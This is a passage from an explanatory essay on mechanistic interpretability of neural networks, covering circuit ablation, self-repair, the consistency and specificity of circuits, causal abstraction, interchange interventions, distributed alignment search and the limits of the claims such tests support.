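Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but didn't test this. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite Rushing and Nanda's later finding that the repair is partial and varies between inputs. A head can therefore look important on one prompt and dispensable on another, even if it does the same thing on both.

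Brief silencing sometimes prevents compensation in animals, but it doesn't here. The backup heads come after most of the name movers in the same pass through the network, so they respond to the ablation before the model produces a word.

Chang and Bergen (2025) argue in *Bigram Subnetworks* that ablating a circuit in the full model tests only necessity. To test sufficiency, they propose adding the circuit to a minimal network whose behavior they already understand and seeing whether the new behavior appears.

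One study looked for the minimal set of parameters a language model needs to predict the next word from the current word alone. About 10 million parameters were enough in models of very different sizes, and most of them were in the first MLP block. Ablating them severely damaged the model's predictions in general. These parameters would be necessary for almost any language task, so their necessity for a particular task explains little about how the model does it.

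### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how often this problem arises in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so two attribution methods provided estimates of the effects. Both multiply the difference between a component's outputs on a normal prompt and on an altered one by an estimate of how strongly the component's output affects the score of the right answer. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages this second estimate over several points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) calculates it with modified rules for tracing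 influence back through the network.

Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples of a task, and defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They then set the circuit's activity to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

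By the usual standard, most of the circuits were necessary. Ablating them did more damage than ablating random sets with the same number and mix of components, although the effect was small for Boolean logic. Li and Subramani also required a circuit to be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one example to the next, and specific, meaning that ablating it hurts its own task more than ablating other circuits does.

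They measured specificity with a gap:

specificity gap for task A = drop on A when its own circuit is ablated − average drop on A when each other task's circuit is ablated

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the circuits for the other five tasks lowers it by 40, 50, 60, 60 and 70 points. The average of those five drops is 56, so the gap is 4 points. Someone who saw only the 60-point drop might think they had found the part of the model that adds.

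| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of component circuits | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Consistency of neuron circuits | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap of component circuits | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity gap of neuron circuits | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Consistency here means the median share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse.

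There were exceptions. When components belonged to the addition circuit but not to the circuit of the task it was compared with, ablating them removed 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not affect performance on that task. The neuron circuits contain no attention heads, so this fits the earlier work on GPT-2, which found that heads perform much of the computation for the task.

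Li and Subramani also compared circuits by their overlap, using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = number of parts in both circuits ÷ number of parts in at least one

Two circuits of 20 components that share 8 have 32 different components between them, so the index is 8/32, or 0.25. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If the circuits being compared were the same size, the two methods' circuits would share about 37% of their components on one task, and EAP-IG's circuits would share about 72% across two tasks. You could then predict a circuit's components better from the method than from the task.

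Part of this overlap may come from the high share of MLP blocks in EAP-IG's circuits, which was more than 93% in the two Gemma models. The smallest of the models has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components. If a method selected 22 of the MLP blocks for each of two tasks, the two circuits would share at least 18, whatever the tasks were. This makes 0.56 less surprising, but it also means that the circuit reveals little about the task. RelP's circuits contained fewer MLP blocks in those models, and its gap was still only 5.4 points.

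Because zero ablation has known problems, Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation. The drops for component circuits correlated closely with the original drops (0.97 for both methods). However, their models were small by current standards, and none of the tasks required writing a long answer or working through several steps.

They also offer a more positive reading of the overlap. A model may reuse general-purpose parts for many tasks, which could be one reason it copes with new ones. In one Llama model, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the words relevant to the task at hand. Such parts deserve study, but "the addition circuit" is the wrong name for them because the model also uses them for other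 tasks.

Circuits can be compared by how much they overlap or by how well each performs on the others' tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses both methods on circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, and five that need reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for the form tasks didn't overlap especially strongly with one another, but they did better on other form tasks than on the reasoning and knowledge tasks, which suggests that circuits with different parts can do similar work.

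### Many circuits that pass the same tests

Stricter tests can still leave more than one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try nearly every possibility. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran each possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

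For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, and found 535.8 on average. One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activity above 0.3 counts as "on", and AND if the threshold is 0.7 instead. Both readings fit the neuron's activity and remain possible as long as the later neurons have readings that match.

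Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry them out. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which swap internal states between inputs, and 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

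These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms, because the researchers counted the same algorithm as two explanations when it appeared in two sets of neurons. The networks are also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They also doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

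Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar variety in language models but drew a less pessimistic conclusion. Their main task was copying, in which the model should predict D after "A B C D … A B C". They kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five models and extracted 75 circuits.

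The circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, but further tests suggested that the models copy rare and common words by the same mechanism. Connections found only with one band also helped with the others, and a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Swapping internal states between bands also suggested that these states were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

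The search procedure helps to explain why the circuits differ. It removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose loss matters. If two connections carry the same signal, the search can remove the one it tests first, because the second still works, but it must then keep the second. A slight change in the inputs can reverse the order of testing, and so change which connection is kept. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits that worked equally well.

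The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search had removed. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists if the tests couldn't have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Their tests detected the difference in the six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components. The tests didn't cover specialization at particular token positions or in features within a component, so the bands might still differ there.

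These two sets of results are compatible. Méloux and colleagues showed that circuits which pass the tests can support different algorithms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that the same computation can be performed by circuits that look different. A circuit diagram is therefore poor evidence of whether two mechanisms are the same. Similarly, equal accuracy didn't show whether the networks that add numbers on a clock used the same algorithm.

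### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues think that researchers studying neural networks are repeating a mistake from neuroscience, that of treating evidence that a part matters as evidence of what it does. They call the first causal relevance and the second causal role, which is the same thing as a computational role. Their paper reports no new experiments. It sets out six principles, which they number from zero:

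0. Every conclusion depends partly on how the researcher measured.
1. The choice of what to study, whether neurons, heads or whole populations, is a hypothesis and may be wrong.
2. Information can be present in a network without the network using it.
3. A part's causal relevance doesn't reveal its causal role.
4. Knowing each part's role doesn't reveal how the parts depend on one another.
5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and then reconsider what they chose to study.

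The disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP illustrates the principle about measurement, and the contrast between component and neuron circuits illustrates the principle about what to study. On unused information, Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision. In that study, activity in much of the visual system showed what category of object people were looking at, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the objects.

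Their main example of relevance without role is the finches that lost their song when Otchy and colleagues suddenly silenced Nif. They compare it to self-repair, because in both cases the result depends on how the rest of the system reacts. The disturbance to HVC made Nif look more important for song than it was, while the backup heads in GPT-2 made the name movers look less important. An experimenter therefore can't correct for such reactions by always adjusting the measured effect in the same direction.

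Hu and colleagues would identify a part's role by first stating the operation it is supposed to perform. They would then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which later quantities should and shouldn't change. The experiment on names and positions in GPT-2 comes close to this. If the earlier heads pass on a position, changing the position should matter and changing the name should not, and that is roughly what happened.

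For the step from roles to organization, they describe an experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues on mice preparing a movement. Activity in a frontal motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement, but each side might have kept the plan by itself or depended on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered, whereas after they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Either side could apparently keep the plan and restore it in the other. The possibility of such a rescue weakened the evidence from silencing one FOF early in the rats' click task, and this experiment suggests that the worry is realistic.

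The principles are useful for finding what a study has left out, but they don't supply the candidate operations. A researcher still has to come up with the idea that attention heads might pass on positions before testing it.

### The case for circuits

Finding a circuit makes it easier to think about what the parts of a model do. Wang and colleagues narrowed 144 attention heads to 26. Because each head matters only at certain word positions, the circuit included just 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. They could then examine each group of heads closely and use what they saw to propose roles to test. Anderson and Sternberg defended necessity tests in animals on the same grounds, that such tests show researchers where to look.

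Follow-up tests can also be much better in a language model than in a brain. Hanna and colleagues note that evidence about human brains comes mostly from injuries or coarse magnetic stimulation, and that researchers can use light to control neurons only in other animals. Even in a mouse, researchers can rarely change what one group of cells sends to a second group without changing what it sends to a third. Path patching routinely does this in a language model. The critics rely on the same access, since they ran every possible subnetwork and found 85 that perform the task, which nobody could do in a mouse's brain.

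Even with full access to a model, some tests require too much computation to run exhaustively. Checking the completeness of a circuit with 26 heads would mean removing more than 67 million different sets of heads, so Wang and colleagues had to sample and search. When they briefly examined the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a small number of heads that directly affected the output, but not all of these attended to the two names.

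Another defense, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. On this view, several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict or control what the network does. This defense works better for prediction than for control. Li and Subramani's evidence suggests that removing one ability from a model by ablating its component circuit will probably damage several others. Interventions on particular directions in the model's activity might be more selective, and they say their results apply less directly to those.

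The strongest cases for circuits come from tasks that researchers already have an algorithm in mind for. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a simple rule solves it, so they knew to look for heads that detect repeated names. Nobody has a comparable rule for answering school science questions, so researchers who list the components that matter for those questions have much less to test.

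## Intervention tests of a stated algorithm in neural networks

A researcher who has an algorithm in mind can use an intervention to test whether the network gives the particular new answer that the algorithm predicts, as well as whether the intervention breaks something. Suppose the algorithm has the network add two numbers and store the result in a certain place. Overwriting that place with a different number should then change the final answer by a known amount. Models fitted to data from silenced animals also make predictions of this kind, but in a network the researcher can choose exactly what to write in.

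### A network that adds three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method with an imaginary network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9, x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network first adds x and y, keeps the result at some site (a chosen group of neurons), and then adds z. They test this with activation patching, copying the site's activity from a run on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), into a run on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), for which the network normally answers 6.

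Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention when they compare its result with an algorithm's prediction. If the site holds x + y, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it holds only x, the answer should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it holds the whole sum, the answer should be 15. Ablating the site could make the answer wrong in all three cases, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't show which value the site holds.

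An answer of 12 shows only how many of the numbers the site holds, not which ones, because each number in this source is three higher than the matching number in the base. A source such as (4, 9, 5) is more useful, because every combination the site might hold gives a different answer.

| What the site holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
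| y | 9 | 13 |
| z | 9 | 8 |
| x + y | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

Swapping the whole site, even with every possible source, can't distinguish a site that holds the sum of x and y from one that holds x and y separately for a later layer to add. Every swap would give the same answer in both cases. Geiger and colleagues take complete success to mean that the network has combined x and y at the site, which is slightly too strong. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would have to look for a part of the site that carries x alone. If swapping that part turns 6 into 9, the site still holds the numbers separately.

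### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction is the general relation that these swaps test for. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory. One needs an algorithm, written as a set of variables with a rule for calculating each from the others. One also needs a map that assigns each variable its own group of neurons and translates the group's activity into a value of the variable. Some neurons can remain unassigned. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the map can translate,

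translation of the network's state after the intervention = the algorithm's state after the matching intervention

In most experiments, researchers compare only the final outputs.

The map simplifies the network by leaving out some neurons, combining a group of others into one variable, and assigning the same value to many different patterns of activity. This is how a network that computes with decimal numbers can carry out an algorithm whose variables are only true or false.

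The theory paper illustrates this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and then compares the two results. With the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false". If the source starts with a square and a triangle, swapping in its result for the first pair should make the output "true", because both pairs then count as not matching. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

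Trained networks rarely agree so perfectly, and for large language models *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the realistic aim as approximate causal abstraction. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy:

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs of inputs for which the swap gives the algorithm's answer ÷ pairs tested

A wrong hypothesis usually scores above zero. Suppose the site in the adding network holds only x. The swap still gives the answer predicted for x + y whenever y is the same in the base and source inputs, which happens 10% of the time. A site with no effect on the output scores 6.7%, because x + y is the same in both inputs 6.7% of the time. On the shapes task, which has only two possible outputs, a worthless hypothesis can score around 50%.

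### From arithmetic to sentences

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two networks trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm can solve the task by comparing the matching phrases of the two sentences, then combining the results step by step to find the relation between the whole sentences. A network based on BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, got 88% of new examples right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%.

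The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network judged correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs of them at each of many candidate sites. For each kind of phrase, they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members gave the predicted verdict. BERT had sizable sets for almost every kind of phrase, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. For the relation between the two sentences' objects ("bread" and "bread" above), the best site was in BERT's fourth layer.

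This is evidence that BERT follows something like the algorithm on some of the examples. The strength of the evidence is harder to judge, because the researchers picked the sets after seeing which swaps had worked, and a set needed only one swap that should have changed the verdict. However, the LSTM did worse under the same generous rule.

They also trained probes, which are small classifiers used to read a quantity from a network's activity. The probes could read the relation between the objects at nearly every site, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. A probe's success doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information.

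High accuracy on the task can't show that a network implements the stated algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that BERT models trained with extra examples, chosen to reflect the algorithm's structure, did the task extremely well but had very low interchange intervention accuracy. When the researchers instead trained BERT directly to respond to swaps as the algorithm would, and assigned the variable to the sixth layer or later, both scores were close to perfect.

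### Swaps that should change nothing

A researcher can also test a hypothesis by making only changes that should not affect the output if the hypothesis is true. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this idea. If a site holds only x + y, replacing its activity for (1, 2, 3) with its activity for (0, 3, 8) should leave the network's output at 6, since the first two numbers add up to 3 in both cases. The output would change to 5 if the site held only x, and to 11 if it held the whole sum.

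A site that does nothing would pass this test. Causal scrubbing therefore also replaces activity that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with activity from randomly chosen inputs. If the network were adding the numbers somewhere else, this replacement would make its answers wrong. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list both causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as ways to show that a feature contributes to a behavior and doesn't just correlate with it.

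Scrubbing can still pass a hypothesis that overstates how much information a site holds. If the hypothesis is that the site holds x, y and z separately, scrubbing can replace the site's activity only with activity from an identical input, which changes nothing. Such a hypothesis passes however the network works, so a good score is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many different swaps.

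### Variables spread over many neurons

For any of these tests a researcher has to know what to swap, and a variable may not have neurons to itself. The theory paper by Geiger and colleagues gives a tiny example. The network receives two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 only if both are 1. In between are two neurons, each of which carries a mixture of the inputs:

first neuron = 0.94a + 0.34b

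second neuron = 0.94b − 0.34a

Let the base be a = 0, b = 1 and the source a = 1, b = 0. Swapping in the source's value of a should make both inputs 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1. But swapping the first neuron leaves both neurons at 0.94, the value they would have if a were 0.56 and b were 1.20. The output stays at 0, and swapping the second neuron instead doesn't change it to 1 either.

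The two formulas are what one gets by turning the axes of a graph by 20 degrees. An experimenter who knew this could turn the axes back, swap a, and turn them again. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn the right turn from data, called distributed alignment search. For a site whose activity is h, the swap is

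new activity = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R h_source, remaining coordinates of R h_base)

where R is a rotation and k is the number of coordinates set aside for the variable. The network continues from the new activity, and a computer compares its output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that they didn't use to find R.

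*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates, some of which may not affect the behavior. The original version needed a manual search for k, the number of coordinates to patch. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapted the method to learn k as well, which makes it practical for larger models.

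*Finding Alignments* reports perfect scores for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another (as "poodle" entails "dog"). The researchers could divide the coordinates that the method found for entailment into parts that carried the identities of the two words, so the network may have been storing both words and working out the relation later. They couldn't divide the equality variable in this way, even though its score was the same. The same check is needed to tell whether the adding network stored a sum or two separate numbers.

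### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search usually considers only rotations. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how much depends on it. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that does the task. The proof needs some further assumptions, which they consider reasonable:

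- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The adding network shows roughly why this works. A layer might hold x, y and z separately, without having added any of them. Because every input produces different activity there, a complicated enough map can act as a codebook that matches each pattern of activity to its input and labels it with the right value of x + y. After a swap, the map turns the labels back into a pattern of activity from which the later layers produce 12. All the swaps come out as predicted, even though the addition is done in the map rather than in the layer.

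Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small reversible neural networks. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of finding the other name in a sentence, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. The algorithm they tried to align with the models notes the order of the names and answers accordingly. With the flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task in training, although less accurately once those models were fully trained.

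In a network trained on the task of matching pairs, apparent evidence about where the network stores the results for each pair disappeared when flexible maps replaced rotations. With rotations, two algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer, but with flexible maps both fitted every layer almost perfectly.

An algorithm that copies the first item and leaves all the comparing until later did not fit, scoring about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map wasn't powerful enough in this case, since the network seemed to keep the first item's identity. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it may be impossible to find with a given amount of data and computing power.

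### A rotation can mislead too

Restricting the map to rotations removes the codebook but leaves a different problem, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues raised in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Patching a subspace (some of the directions within a site's activity) can change the output exactly as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use that subspace.

Three neurons are enough to show how. Let the network receive a number x and simply return it. Neuron A holds x but connects to nothing. Neuron B is always 0, although the output depends on it. Neuron C holds x and does the real work:

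output = 2B + C

Suppose a site consists of two neurons, A and B. The base is 1 and the source is 5. A researcher swaps the activity along the direction in which A and B rise together. A is higher by 4 in the source than in the base and B is unchanged, so their average is higher by 2, and the swap raises both neurons by 2.

| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
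| Swap along the shared direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Swap A and B completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping along the shared direction gives the source's answer for any two numbers, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the network passes no information through that site. The swap transfers the difference in A's activity between the two inputs into B, a neuron that is normally silent. Distributed alignment search could easily choose this direction, because it searches for directions that make the swaps succeed.

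A researcher could catch the mistake using the last row. If part of a site seems to carry a variable but swapping the whole site has no effect, the part probably doesn't carry it in normal use. The researcher could also notice that B is 2 after the swap, a value it never has otherwise.

In a published reply, several of the researchers behind distributed alignment search argued that some good explanations would count as illusions by the same definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the paper it answers.) The reply gives a reason to doubt that the problem is common, but it doesn't make the score in the table more informative, so a researcher who reports a successful subspace should still do the checks.

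### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks store information, not that researchers should give it up. If a researcher has reason to think that a variable lies along straight directions in the activity, a linear map such as a rotation is a sensible choice.

Their own results make this look reasonable. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would expect if the score depended on what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, as if the map had learned some of the task.

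Whether language models store their variables linearly is an open question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly not linear. It also says that nobody had yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model and shown that it has a causal role. The lack of such a finding gives some support to linear maps, but less than it might seem, because researchers have mostly looked with linear tools.

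We can test the map on new inputs without settling this. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on sentences they hadn't seen in training, but their accuracy was low when those sentences also used names absent from training. An algorithm that uses the order of the names should work with any names, so the low accuracy suggests that the maps depended on familiar ones. The new inputs should therefore differ from the training inputs in whatever the algorithm treats as irrelevant. For the adding network, one could learn the map without any input in which x is 7, then test it on inputs in which x is 7.

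Another control is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the map scores as well there as in the trained network, the score is no evidence of what training produced. Researchers who used probes had a similar debate about how complex a probe should be, and some trained probes on a meaningless task to see how much they could memorize. They never reached agreement, and Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complex a map should be.

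Several algorithms can pass the test even when the maps are simple. Méloux and colleagues matched two different algorithms perfectly to parts of the same tiny network. In these tests, researchers state an algorithm first and then search for a place where it fits, so a perfect score doesn't rule out algorithms they never tried. As in the click task, the remedy is to find a swap for which the two algorithms predict different answers.

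### What the tests entitle researchers to claim

Joshi and colleagues think that researchers often claim more than their interventions can support. They sort claims using Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from correlations to the effects of interventions, and then to claims about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Suppose researchers change the activity in one layer of a language model, and the model refuses harmful requests more often. They can conclude that changing this layer affects refusals under the conditions they tested, but not yet that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new tricks for getting around refusals.

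Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a stronger claim than the method supported. This doesn't mean that half of the claims were wrong. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which are similar to the verbs that Krakauer and colleagues object to in neuroscience. Joshi and colleagues accept that some of this wording may just be convention in the field.

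They are stricter than they need to be about single cases. They put the claim that a component was necessary for the answer to a particular prompt on the top rung, where a researcher needs a model of what to hold fixed. But in a network, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the component. It is still uncertain which kind of ablation should count as removing the component.

They give more useful advice on alternatives, asking researchers to state which explanations their experiments can't tell apart. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if the sentiment and the topic of a text always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can show which of the two a direction in the network represents.

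Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state where a result should hold. They cite edits to language models that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. A careful claim about the adding network might be that, for numbers from 0 to 9, swapping the activity at a certain site almost always gives the answer predicted by x + y, but that the swaps so far can't show whether the site stores the sum or the two numbers side by side.
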